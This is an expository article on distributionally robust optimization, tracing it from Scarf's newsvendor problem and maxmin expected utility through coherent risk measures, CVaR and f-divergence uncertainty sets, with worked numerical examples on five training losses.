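# Distributionally Robust Optimization: Training Against the Worst Distribution in an Uncertainty Set

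## Training against a set of distributions instead of one

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) fits a model, or makes any other decision under uncertainty, so that it performs acceptably on every probability distribution in a chosen collection, not just one. Operations researchers use it to set stock levels and choose investments. In machine learning, the decision is which model parameters to use, and the collection usually consists of distributions that resemble the training data. The survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, places DRO between two older methods. Stochastic programming optimizes the average outcome under a single distribution that the modeller assumes is known. Robust optimization guards against the worst single outcome in a set and uses no probabilities. DRO optimizes the average outcome under the worst distribution in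 the collection.

### The ordinary objective and the robust one

Most supervised learning follows empirical risk minimization (ERM). The practitioner has n training examples z₁, …, zₙ, each a pair of an input x and a label y, and a loss function ℓ(θ, z) that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

min over θ of (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

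This average estimates the expected loss under P, the distribution that the training examples come from. The expected loss itself cannot be computed, so ERM in effect replaces P with the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n examples weight 1/n.

Low expected loss under P is useful only if the deployment data also come from P or a distribution close to it. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that ERM implicitly assumes this. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) state in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that ERM gives no protection when the training and deployment distributions differ. A model with a small average loss can still do very badly on cases that were rare in training but become common later.

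DRO changes the objective to

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)]

Here U is the uncertainty set (much of the literature calls it the ambiguity set), Q is any distribution in it, and E_Q is the expected value under Q. The inner maximum is the model's worst-case loss. The formula describes a game in which the learner commits to θ, then an imagined adversary inspects the model and picks the distribution in U on which it does worst. The learner knows this will happen, so its best choice is the θ with the smallest worst-case loss.

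In DRO, the adversary moves after the decision maker because the method hedges against a change that happens after the decision, a point Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. Classical robust statistics instead tries to undo the influence of outliers and errors that corrupted the data beforehand. The two approaches can conflict, since a robust statistician may want to discount an odd, high-loss example that a DRO adversary will emphasize.

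The formula doesn't specify which distributions U contains, and without some restriction no training method can do well against the adversary. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs, where the pictures stay the same but every label flips. Someone who sees only the new pictures cannot tell whether the labels have flipped, so no training method can prepare for both cases. A useful set therefore has to exclude some distributions, and choosing which ones to exclude means making an assumption about deployment. Much of the debate over DRO is about whether the shifts that a given set allows are the ones that occur in deployment.

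### Five losses

Take a model with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2 on five training examples. Under ERM each example has weight 0.2 and the mean is 0.4. Now let the adversary double the weight of the last example to 0.4, taking 0.05 from each of the other four, which leaves them with 0.15 apiece. The expected loss becomes

0.15 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60

The model makes the same errors as before, and only the frequency of the hard case has changed. A second model with a loss of 0.5 on all five examples has a higher average training loss than the first, but its average stays at 0.5 under any reweighting. If U contains the distribution above, the robust objective therefore ranks the second model ahead of the first. Whether this ranking is right depends on how common cases like the fifth will be in deployment, which we can't determine from the training losses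 alone.

The density ratio, r = dQ/dP, is the factor by which Q reweights each example. In the reweighting above, it equals 0.75 for the first four examples and 2 for the fifth. Density ratios average to 1 under P because the probabilities in Q add up to 1. Hu and colleagues use them to rewrite the expected loss under Q as E_P[r · ℓ(θ, z)], which is the expected loss under P with each example weighted by the adversary's choice of r.

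### How far the adversary may go

The usual way to restrict the adversary is to choose a distance measure and a radius ρ, and let U contain every distribution within ρ of P. The distance measure matters at least as much as the radius.

An f-divergence of Q from P is the average E_P[f(r)], where r is the density ratio of Q to P and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when Q = P. Two choices of f are common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(r) = r log r. With natural logarithms, its value for the reweighting above is (4 × 0.75 log 0.75 + 2 log 2)/5, or about 0.105. The chi-square divergence uses f(r) = (r − 1)²/2, which gives (4 × 0.03125 + 0.5)/5 = 0.125. Some authors, including Kuhn and colleagues, drop the factor of one half, which doubles every chi-square value, so radii from different papers need converting before they are compared.

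With a chi-square radius of 0.125 the distribution that doubles the last weight just gets in, and with a radius of 0.1 it does not. It is not quite the worst member of the larger set. The adversary does slightly better by taking more weight from the example with loss 0.1 than from the one with loss 0.3; the best ratios are roughly 0.63, 0.75, 0.75, 0.88 and 1.99, and the expected loss rises to 0.602. At radius 0.5 the worst-case loss is about 0.80. At radius 2 the adversary can put all the weight on the last example and reach 1.2, and a larger radius adds nothing. At radius 0 the objective is plain ERM. (For large datasets practitioners avoid this search over weights by means of a dual form, an equivalent minimization over one or two numbers. A related set caps each ratio at 1/α, and its worst-case loss is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average loss over the worst fraction α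 of cases.)

The ceiling of 1.2 exists because a reweighting adversary can only use existing examples. The support of a distribution is the region to which it gives positive probability. Formally, a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). For example, a uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 has that interval as its support, so 1.5 lies outside it. The support of the empirical distribution is the set of training examples. If Q gives any probability to something outside the support of P, the KL and chi-square divergences are both infinite, so an uncertainty set of any finite radius excludes Q.

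The Wasserstein distance lifts this restriction by penalizing the movement of probability instead. It uses a transport cost c(z, z′), the penalty for turning data point z into z′; the simplest choice is the distance between them. A transport plan specifies how much probability goes from each point of one distribution to each point of the other, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total transport cost of any plan. (If the transport cost is a power of the distance, one takes the corresponding root of that total.) Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand and the plan as instructions for shovelling one into the shape of the other.

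In the five-loss example, if the adversary keeps every weight at 0.2 and moves the fifth data point a distance of 1, to a place where the model's loss is 2.2, the expected loss becomes (0.8 + 2.2)/5 = 0.60, the same as before. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, because a fifth of the probability moved one unit. The KL divergence is infinite, because the new point was not in the data. Two sets can therefore allow the same increase in a model's expected loss through different changes to the data, one making the hard case more frequent and the other making it harder.

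### What can change between training and deployment

Real distribution shifts have structure that a distance between distributions doesn't capture. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be split into P(x), the distribution of inputs, and P(y|x), the relation of label to input, and a shift may affect either part or both. Covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs, turning P(x)P(y|x) into Q(x)P(y|x) in the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on shift in language data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an example from US census data, using the task of predicting whether a person in California earns more than $50,000. They drew 80% of the training data from people aged about 25 or younger and reversed the proportions in the test data. They reasoned that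 this would leave P(y|x) largely unchanged, because unrecorded economic conditions are much the same for everyone in one state.

If only the age mix changes, the density ratio in that example is 0.25 for the young and 4 for the old, and the chi-square divergence is 0.8 × 0.28125 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.125. That is nine times the radius at which the hard example could double its weight. A ball large enough to include the age shift also includes every other reweighting of the same size, most of them unrelated to age. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) describes the general problem that a ball around P specifies the size of a shift without modelling how it arises.

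In conditional shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the relationship between inputs and labels changes, so P(x)P(y|x) becomes P(x)Q(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, which are called soda in some parts of the United States and pop in others, so the right label for the same picture depends on the region. When Liu and colleagues applied an income classifier from California to Puerto Rico, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%, and they attributed most of the loss to a change in how income relates to the recorded characteristics. A reweighting adversary can imitate such a change only where the training data contain both outcomes for similar people, by giving more weight to one outcome.

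In subpopulation shift, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, models the training distribution as a weighted mixture of groups whose weights can differ at test time. In one of its tasks, recognizing land use from satellite images, a standard model reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. If 90% of the test images came from the Americas and 10% from Africa, overall accuracy would be about 53%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 35%.

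These types overlap. If two groups differ in how labels relate to inputs, and the inputs do not reveal the group, then a change in the groups' proportions is also a conditional shift. The distinction between covariate and conditional shift is not always well defined either. In another example from the textbook chapter, a cat-and-dog classifier is trained only on photographs and then has to classify cartoons. Chen and Xia prove that P(y|x) is arbitrary outside the support of the training inputs, so the training distribution does not determine what label a cartoon should have. Calling this covariate shift because a cartoon cat is still a cat assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same, and no number of photographs can test that assumption.

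### Sampling error and real change

DRO serves two purposes that the literature often conflates. Blanchet and colleagues distinguish them by the mismatch each addresses. In the first case, the deployment data come from P, but the n training examples represent P imperfectly. In the second, the deployment distribution differs from P, so even knowing P exactly would not help.

In the five-loss example, the equal weights could be a result of sampling error. If cases like the fifth make up 40% of the population, a sample of five will still contain at most one of them about a third of the time. The distribution with expected loss 0.60 would then be the true one. An error that large practically never happens in a sample of 1,000, so an uncertainty set meant to cover sampling error can shrink as data accumulate. Hu and colleagues note that several earlier papers on f-divergence sets let the radius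 fall in proportion to 1/n. A radius of 0.125 for five examples would then become 0.000625 for 1,000. In the limit, the set shrinks to P and the robust objective becomes the ordinary expected loss, as intended, since the goal is to do well on P.

To protect against real change, the radius has to match the size of the change that the model should withstand. It should not shrink as n grows, because more data from California do not bring California any closer to Puerto Rico. Hu and colleagues keep the radius fixed for this reason. The resulting model can differ from the ERM model even with unlimited data, and its robustness may come with a higher average loss on P, as it did for the flat model with losses of 0.5.

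Most of the theory treats DRO as a tool against overfitting. According to Li and colleagues, most existing guarantees require the radius to vanish as n grows, so a practitioner can learn little from them about shifts of any real size. For Wasserstein sets, Li and colleagues bound the loss in the deployment environment. For ERM, the bound contains a term proportional to the distance between the training and deployment distributions. For DRO, that term depends only on the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest member of the set, so a radius of 0.2 reduces a shift of 0.5 to one of 0.3. DRO also incurs a penalty that grows with the radius, so a practitioner who makes the set too large gives up performance to guard against changes that don't occur. With a small dataset from a changing population, the single radius ρ has to account for both overfitting and distribution shift.

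## 1958 to 2010: known moments, ambiguity and risk measures

The earliest uncertainty sets were defined by known moments instead of a radius. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a seller who must order stock before seeing demand and knows only its mean μ and standard deviation σ. Operations researchers call the seller's task the newsvendor problem, because unsold newspapers are worthless the next day. Scarf's uncertainty set contains every distribution on the non-negative numbers with this mean and standard deviation.

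### Scarf's order

The seller pays c for each unit, sells at price p and throws away what is left. An order of q units brings an expected profit of p · E[min(q, D)] − cq, where D is the random demand. A seller who knew the distribution would look at the ratio k = 1 − c/p and order just enough to cover demand with probability k. Scarf's seller instead picks the order whose smallest expected profit over the set is largest. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the solution as

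q* = μ + (σ/2) · (2k − 1) / √(k(1 − k))

if k is greater than σ²/(μ² + σ²). If k is smaller, the seller should order nothing.

Suppose demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and a unit costs 2 and sells for 10. Then k = 0.8, the fraction in the formula is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the order is 100 + 10 × 1.5 = 115.

The worst distribution for an order of this size puts all its probability on two values, q − √((q − μ)² + σ²) and q + √((q − μ)² + σ²). The square root is 25, so demand is either 90, with probability 0.8, or 140, with probability 0.2. This distribution has mean 100 and variance 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,600 = 400, so it belongs to the set. The seller's expected profit under it is 10 × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 115) − 230 = 720.

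No distribution in the set is worse for the seller than the two-point distribution. Mean demand is fixed, so the adversary can hurt the seller only by raising the expected unmet demand, the average of max(0, D − 115). The parabola (D − 90)²/100 lies on or above that function everywhere and touches it at 90 and 140. The parabola's average depends only on the mean and variance of demand, so it is (400 + 10²)/100 = 5 for every distribution in the set. Expected unmet demand is therefore at most 5 units, and this bound is reached by the two-point distribution, which leaves 0.2 × 25 = 5 units unmet on average.

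This caution can reduce expected profit very little. If demand is in fact normal, the best order is 117 units, with an expected profit of 744.0, and Scarf's order of 115 has an expected profit of 743.8. Scarf compared the two rules for a mean and variance of 50 and, as Das and colleagues recount, found them very close for k between 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range, the orders differ more. If the unit cost in the example falls to 0.10, so that k = 0.99, Scarf's rule orders 198 units, while the rule that assumes normal demand orders 147.

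Critics have called the model too conservative because nobody expects demand to take just two values. Das and colleagues reply that the seller uses only the order, and that the same order is optimal when demand follows a far less artificial distribution, a Student t with two degrees of freedom and its lower part replaced by zero. That distribution has a heavy upper tail and infinite variance, so it is not in Scarf's set. In their experiments with high values of k, the robust order outperformed the order that was optimal for an exponential or lognormal distribution once they mixed a little heavy-tailed demand into that distribution. The extra stock at k = 0.99 is therefore sensible only if demand is sometimes very large, which the seller cannot tell from a mean and a standard deviation.

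Some researchers changed the criterion instead. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, compared Scarf's rule with rules that minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the cost beyond what a seller who knew the distribution would pay. The choice between the two criteria hardly matters in one of their examples, where mean demand is 900 and the standard deviation is 122. Scarf's rule orders 915 units and has a largest regret of 486, while the order that minimizes the largest regret is 912 units, with a largest regret of 463.

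### Ellsberg's urns and maxmin expected utility

Scarf's criterion conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. In Leonard Savage's version of that theory, a person without objective probabilities acts on subjective ones, so the seller should choose one distribution and maximize expected profit under it. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment that challenges this view. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) describes it with two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour. The subject has no information about the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100.

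Many people are indifferent between red and black in each urn but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability can explain these preferences. Someone who prefers an even chance to a bet on black from B must think black has a probability below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think red also has a probability below one half, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

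Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the choices with a set of probabilities. Suppose utility equals dollars, and the subject considers any chance of black from B between 0.3 and 0.7 possible and judges each bet by its lowest expected value. A bet on black from B is then worth $30, because the chance of black could be as low as 0.3. A bet on red from B is also worth $30, because the chance of black could be as high as 0.7. Either bet on A is worth $50.

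Their theorem identifies the preferences that lead to this rule. Most of its axioms are standard, such as the requirement that a person can rank all options consistently. Two are not:

- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Letting a fair coin choose the colour of a bet on urn B gives a winning chance of one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 although each bet alone is worth $30.
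- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same constant option never changes which of them a person prefers. The classical axiom demands this for every third option and so rules out the coin-flip hedge. A constant option cannot hedge anything.

A person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks each option f by

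min over Q in C of E_Q[u(f)]

This is maxmin expected utility. Replacing utility with loss turns the minimum into a maximum and gives the DRO objective. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their result to the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed for statistical decisions in 1950. The theorem derives C from the person's choices, and even someone with a foolish set can satisfy the axioms, so a modeller needs other grounds for choosing the distributions in U.

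A standard objection is that maxmin ignores everything except the worst case. The subject above would take a sure $31 over a bet on black from urn B, even though the bet is worth more than $31 at nearly every composition they consider possible, and as much as $70 at one end. The usual reply is that "worst case" refers to the worst distribution in C, not the worst outcome, and that C need not be large. Someone who finds the choice of $31 absurd does not take a chance of 0.3 seriously. If their range is 0.4 to 0.6, the bet's worst-case value is $40, so they take the bet.

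The reply is sound, but it still ignores a distribution just outside the set, even if it barely differs from one that counts in full. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe a softer rule, due to Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), that admits many distributions but attaches a penalty to each. An implausible distribution then matters only if the expected loss under it is high enough to outweigh its penalty.

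### Coherent risk measures

The same mathematics arose in finance from the question of how much capital a bank must hold against a risky position. Banks commonly used value at risk, the smallest amount of capital that keeps the probability of a shortfall below a chosen level. This measure can require more capital for a combined portfolio than for its parts held separately, which discourages diversification. Suppose two independent loans of 100 each have a 4% chance of total loss, and the permitted shortfall probability is 5%. Each loan alone needs no capital, because 4% is below the limit. Together they have a 7.84% chance of at least one default, so the pair needs 100. Föllmer and Weber add that value at risk does not account for the size of losses beyond its threshold.

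Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a better measure should have. Write R(L) for the capital required against a random loss L. The measure R is coherent if

- a position that loses at least as much in every scenario needs at least as much capital;
- adding a certain loss of m raises the requirement by m;
- multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies its requirement by that number;
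- R(L₁ + L₂) ≤ R(L₁) + R(L₂), so that combining positions never raises the total.

None of these properties mentions an adversary or a set of distributions. Yet under mild technical conditions every coherent risk measure has the form

R(L) = sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L]

for some set 𝒬 of distributions, where the supremum (sup) is the maximum whenever the maximum exists. The converse is easy to check. For the fourth property, a single distribution must serve as the worst case for L₁ + L₂, while R(L₁) and R(L₂) can each use a different one, so the sum on the right cannot be smaller. For the harder direction, one collects every Q whose expected loss never exceeds R(L) for any L, and a duality argument shows that these distributions together reach R(L).

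Anyone who minimizes a coherent risk measure is therefore solving a DRO problem, even if they are sure the distribution will never change. Dislike of large losses under a known distribution and doubt about the distribution can lead to the same objective, so we can't tell from the formula alone which of the two a model's designer had in mind.

Föllmer and Weber question the third property because it makes any acceptable position acceptable at a million times the size. Dropping it, while still requiring that diversification never increases risk, gives the wider class of convex risk measures. For these, R(L) is the supremum over Q of E_Q[L] minus a penalty for Q, which is the same form as the softer rule from decision theory.

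### Conditional value at risk

The most widely used coherent measure is CVaR, also called expected shortfall or average value at risk. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.05, CVaR is 80 for each of the two loans and about 103 for the pair, below the sum of 160.

In the five-loss example (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2), the worst 40% are the last two losses, so CVaR is (0.3 + 1.2)/2 = 0.75. The cap of 1/α on the density ratios, which defines the set 𝒬 for CVaR, is 2.5 here, so the adversary raises the last two weights from 0.2 to 0.5. These two weights use up all the probability, so the other three examples drop out of the objective. Because of the same cap, no group that makes up at least 40% of the data can have an average loss above 0.75.

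Computing CVaR does not require sorting the losses or searching over weights. It equals

min over η of η + (1/α) · E_P[max(0, ℓ − η)]

where ℓ is the loss and η is a threshold. Only losses above the threshold contribute to the second term. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by the same amount times P(ℓ > η)/α, so the minimum lies where a fraction α of the losses exceeds η. For the five losses:

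| η | average excess over η | η + average excess / 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

Every threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 gives the minimum. Training a model on this formula means minimizing over η and the parameters θ together, which turns the game against an adversary into a single minimization.

### Moment sets estimated from data

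Scarf's set assumes that the seller knows the mean and variance exactly. In practice both are estimates, and *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) points out how poor they can be in finance, where estimates of mean returns are notoriously unstable and errors can ruin a portfolio that looked optimal on past data. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allowed for this error. For a vector of uncertain quantities z, with estimated mean m̂ and estimated covariance matrix Σ̂, their set contains the distributions Q on a given support that satisfy

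(E_Q[z] − m̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E_Q[z] − m̂) ≤ γ₁

E_Q[(z − m̂)(z − m̂)ᵀ] ≼ γ₂ Σ̂

The first condition keeps the mean of Q close to the estimated mean. The second limits the spread around the estimated mean in every direction. For a single quantity with estimated mean 100 and standard deviation 20, setting γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.1 allows means from 98 to 102 and an average squared distance from 100 of up to 440. Delage and Ye derived values of γ₁ and γ₂, based on the number of observations, for which the set contains the true distribution with high probability.

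Delage and Ye also showed how to solve the resulting problem efficiently for a wide range of cost functions. Their method generalizes the parabola from Scarf's problem by searching numerically for the quadratic function that lies above the loss everywhere and has the smallest worst-case average. In a test on portfolio selection, the robust portfolios performed better on real daily returns. They called the approach distributionally robust optimization, a name still used today. In a later talk, *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in the DRSP*, Delage (2015) described the tension between choosing a set that captures what the modeller knows about the distribution and choosing one that allows an efficient algorithm. Means and covariances are much better at allowing efficient algorithms than at capturing what the modeller knows.

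Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. If demand is 98 on 99 days out of 100 and 299 on the other day, it has a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 20, like the normal demand in Scarf's problem. For photographs, a set that fixes the mean and covariance of the pixels also contains random noise with that mean and covariance. More data make the estimates in Delage and Ye's set more precise, but such distributions stay in the set even when they clearly don't fit the data.

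The profit lost by keeping them need not shrink with more data either. Suppose demand is exponential with mean and standard deviation 100, and a unit costs 4 and sells for 10. With a million sales records, a seller could see the shape of the distribution, order 92 and earn about 233. Under Scarf's rule, the seller would still order 120 and earn about 218, or roughly 6% less.

Adding higher moments does not always help. Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, constructed pairs of demand distributions with identical moments. With k = 0.8, their theorem covers a pair in which demand is almost always 1 under one distribution and almost always 200 under the other. Any order below 20 earns less than a tenth of the best possible profit under the second distribution, and any order of 20 or more loses money under the first. Choosing the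 order at random does not help. The construction relies on rare, enormous demands. If demand is bounded, the full list of moments determines the distribution, but a finite sample cannot provide that list.

Moment sets still suit problems where only a few summary statistics are available. Li (2026), in *Extreme-Case Distorted Utility under Moment Ambiguity*, extended Scarf's bound to criteria that emphasize the tails and applied the result to computing capacity for generative AI, where it lowered the required capacity while still meeting the service target. Someone training a model, however, has the individual examples, not just their averages. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the implausible distributions in moment sets led researchers to build sets around the empirical distribution instead, with a radius that can shrink to zero as data accumulate.

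## 2005 to 2013: sets of reweighted data and their dual form

A modeller with the individual examples can let the adversary reweight them, within some distance of the equal weights that ERM uses. In 2005 Drew Bagnell brought an adversary with bounded influence over the test distribution into supervised learning, using an algorithm that wraps around existing learning methods. In operations research, *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) developed a general method for f-divergence sets, and the final version appeared in *Management Science* in 2013. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) focused on the KL divergence and allowed continuous and unbounded distributions, whereas earlier work had assumed a finite list of outcomes.

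The obstacle was computational, because with a million examples the adversary has a million weights to choose, and the best weights change whenever the model does. Both papers replace this search with a minimization over one or two numbers.

### From n weights to two numbers

Hold the model fixed and write ℓ for its loss on an example. The adversary's problem is to

maximize E_P[r · ℓ] over r ≥ 0, subject to E_P[f(r)] ≤ ρ and E_P[r] = 1

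The first step replaces the two constraints with prices. Let λ ≥ 0 be the price of divergence and η the price of weight. The adversary now maximizes

E_P[r · ℓ] + λ(ρ − E_P[f(r)]) + η(1 − E_P[r])

over all r ≥ 0. For any r that satisfies the original constraints, the second term is at least zero and the third is exactly zero, so the new objective is no smaller than the old one. Its maximum is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whatever the prices.

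Next, collect the terms that contain r:

λρ + η + E_P[r(ℓ − η) − λf(r)]

No constraint links the ratios of different examples any more, so the adversary can choose each one separately. The solution uses the convex conjugate of f, defined as

f*(s) = max over r ≥ 0 of rs − f(r)

An example with loss ℓ then contributes λf*((ℓ − η)/λ). The last step chooses the prices that make the upper bound as low as possible:

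worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 and η of λρ + η + λ · E_P[f*((ℓ − η)/λ)]

This is the dual form, with λ = 0 taken as a limit. The two sides are equal by a standard theorem of convex optimization, which applies because the adversary's problem is concave and the equal weights r = 1 have zero divergence, strictly less than ρ.

To train a model, the practitioner minimizes the right-hand side over θ, λ and η together. If the loss is convex in θ, as in linear or logistic regression, this joint problem is also convex, so any local minimum is global. The joint problem is convex because, for any fixed r ≥ 0, r(ℓ − η) − λf(r) is a non-negative multiple of a convex function plus terms linear in λ and η. Taking the maximum over r and averaging over examples both preserve convexity. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so a local minimum may not be global, but the dual form still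 gives the correct worst-case loss at each θ.

Ben-Tal and colleagues worked out the conjugates for the common divergences and showed that standard solvers can handle most of the resulting problems efficiently when the underlying decision problem is convex. For KL sets, the later paper *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) rewrites the problem as an exponential cone program, which general-purpose software can solve directly.

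### KL sets and exponential tilting

For the KL divergence, f(r) = r log r. The maximum of rs − r log r lies at r = e^(s−1), which gives f*(s) = e^(s−1). Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero then eliminates η, and the dual form becomes

min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)]

The adversary's ratios are

r = e^(ℓ/λ) / E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)]

Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. The parameter λ acts as a temperature. The weights stay nearly equal when λ is large and concentrate on the largest losses when it is small.

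For the five losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2 at temperature 0.5, the exponentials e^(ℓ/0.5) are about 1.22, 1.49, 1.49, 1.82 and 11.02, which sum to 17.05. Dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.07, 0.09, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.65. The expected loss under these weights is 0.850, and their KL divergence from equal weights is 0.473.

To check the dual, fix the radius at 0.473 and try several temperatures:

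| λ | λρ + λ log E_P[e^(ℓ/λ)] |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.934 |
| 0.4 | 0.861 |
| 0.5 | 0.850 |
| 0.6 | 0.858 |
| 1.0 | 0.970 |

Every row gives a valid upper bound, and the lowest bound equals the expected loss under the adversary's weights, so no other weights within the radius can give a higher expected loss.

A larger radius ρ lowers the best temperature λ, and Hu and Hong proved that λ reaches zero once ρ is at least log(1/κ), where κ is the probability of the largest loss. Here κ = 1/5, so a radius of log 5, or about 1.61, lets the adversary put all the weight on the last example. With a million examples and a single largest loss, the required radius is only about 13.8.

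The same calculation applies to groups. If a group makes up a share β of the data, moving all the weight to it while keeping its internal proportions gives a KL divergence of log(1/β). A KL set of radius ρ therefore includes this reweighting for every group with a share of at least e^(−ρ), so the group's average loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. A radius of 0.473 covers groups that make up at least 62% of the data. Covering every group that makes up at least 10% requires a radius of 2.3.

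Fixing λ in advance, instead of minimizing over it, gives a penalized version of the problem. The adversary may then choose any reweighting, but its objective is reduced by λ for each unit of KL divergence, as in the softer rule of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini. Hu and Hong note that Hansen and Sargent had already used this form in robust control to guard against misspecified models.

If the loss is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, tilting raises the mean but keeps the distribution normal with the same standard deviation. The worst distribution in the KL set of radius ρ has mean μ + σ√(2ρ). For example, when μ and σ are both 0.4 and ρ is 0.125, the mean rises to 0.6.

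However, Hu and Hong proved that the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius if the loss has such a heavy tail that E_P[e^(sℓ)] is infinite for every s > 0. For example, suppose the probability of a loss above t is 1/t², so that the average loss is finite. The adversary can raise the probability of a loss above one million from 10⁻¹² to 0.001. This takes only about 0.02 of KL divergence, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, but it adds at least about 1,000 to the expected loss. On a finite dataset, the worst-case loss is finite because it cannot exceed the largest observed loss, but with losses like these it keeps growing as data accumulate.

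### The Cressie–Read family

KL and chi-square belong to a family of divergences that the statisticians Noel Cressie and Timothy Read introduced for count data. Its members have

f_k(r) = (r^k − kr + k − 1) / (k(k − 1))

Setting k = 2 gives (r − 1)²/2, the chi-square function. As k approaches 1, the formula approaches r log r − r + 1, which yields the KL divergence because r averages to 1. Setting k = 1/2 gives a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. As k approaches 0, the limit yields the KL divergence with the two distributions exchanged.

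For k > 1, limiting the divergence to ρ amounts to limiting the average of r^k to 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. The best λ then has a closed form, and after a shift of η the dual reduces to one number:

min over η of η + (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · (E_P[max(0, ℓ − η)^q])^(1/q), where q = k/(k − 1)

For the chi-square divergence, q = 2 and the leading factor is √(1 + 2ρ). At radius 0.125, the minimum for the five losses is 0.602, at η = −0.41. This minimum matches the result of the direct search over weights in the first section.

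CVaR is at the other end of the family, where k goes to infinity and the radius grows so that the factor in front stays at 1/α. In this limit, the bound on the average of r^k becomes a cap of 1/α on every ratio, q falls to 1, and the formula becomes the dual form of CVaR. If the radius stayed fixed, the factor would approach 1, and in the limit the adversary could no longer reweight the data.

The choice of k determines how steeply weight rises with loss. The adversary's ratio is proportional to max(0, ℓ − η) raised to the power 1/(k − 1). For chi-square, weight rises in a straight line above the threshold η. For CVaR it is flat above the threshold, and near k = 1 it approaches the exponential curve of KL. The following weights on the five examples all produce a worst-case loss of 0.75:

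| Set | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, radius 0.295 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

KL and chi-square nearly agree here. A gradient step on the CVaR objective, by contrast, would use only two of the five examples.

### An adversary that sees only losses

In all these formulas, an example's weight depends only on its loss. This is because an f-divergence from the empirical distribution does not change when two examples swap weights, so the uncertainty set contains no information about which examples resemble each other or what they depict.

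Suppose two chest X-rays both have a loss of 1.2. One comes from a hospital that supplied few training images, and the other has the wrong label. The adversary gives them equal weight, so training pushes the model to fit both. This helps patients at that hospital but also teaches the model an error. Changing the radius or the divergence cannot separate the two cases, because examples with equal loss get equal weight under every f-divergence.

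The age shift in the Californian income data has a KL divergence of 0.83. A KL set of that radius also lets the adversary discard the 56% of examples with the lowest losses, regardless of age.

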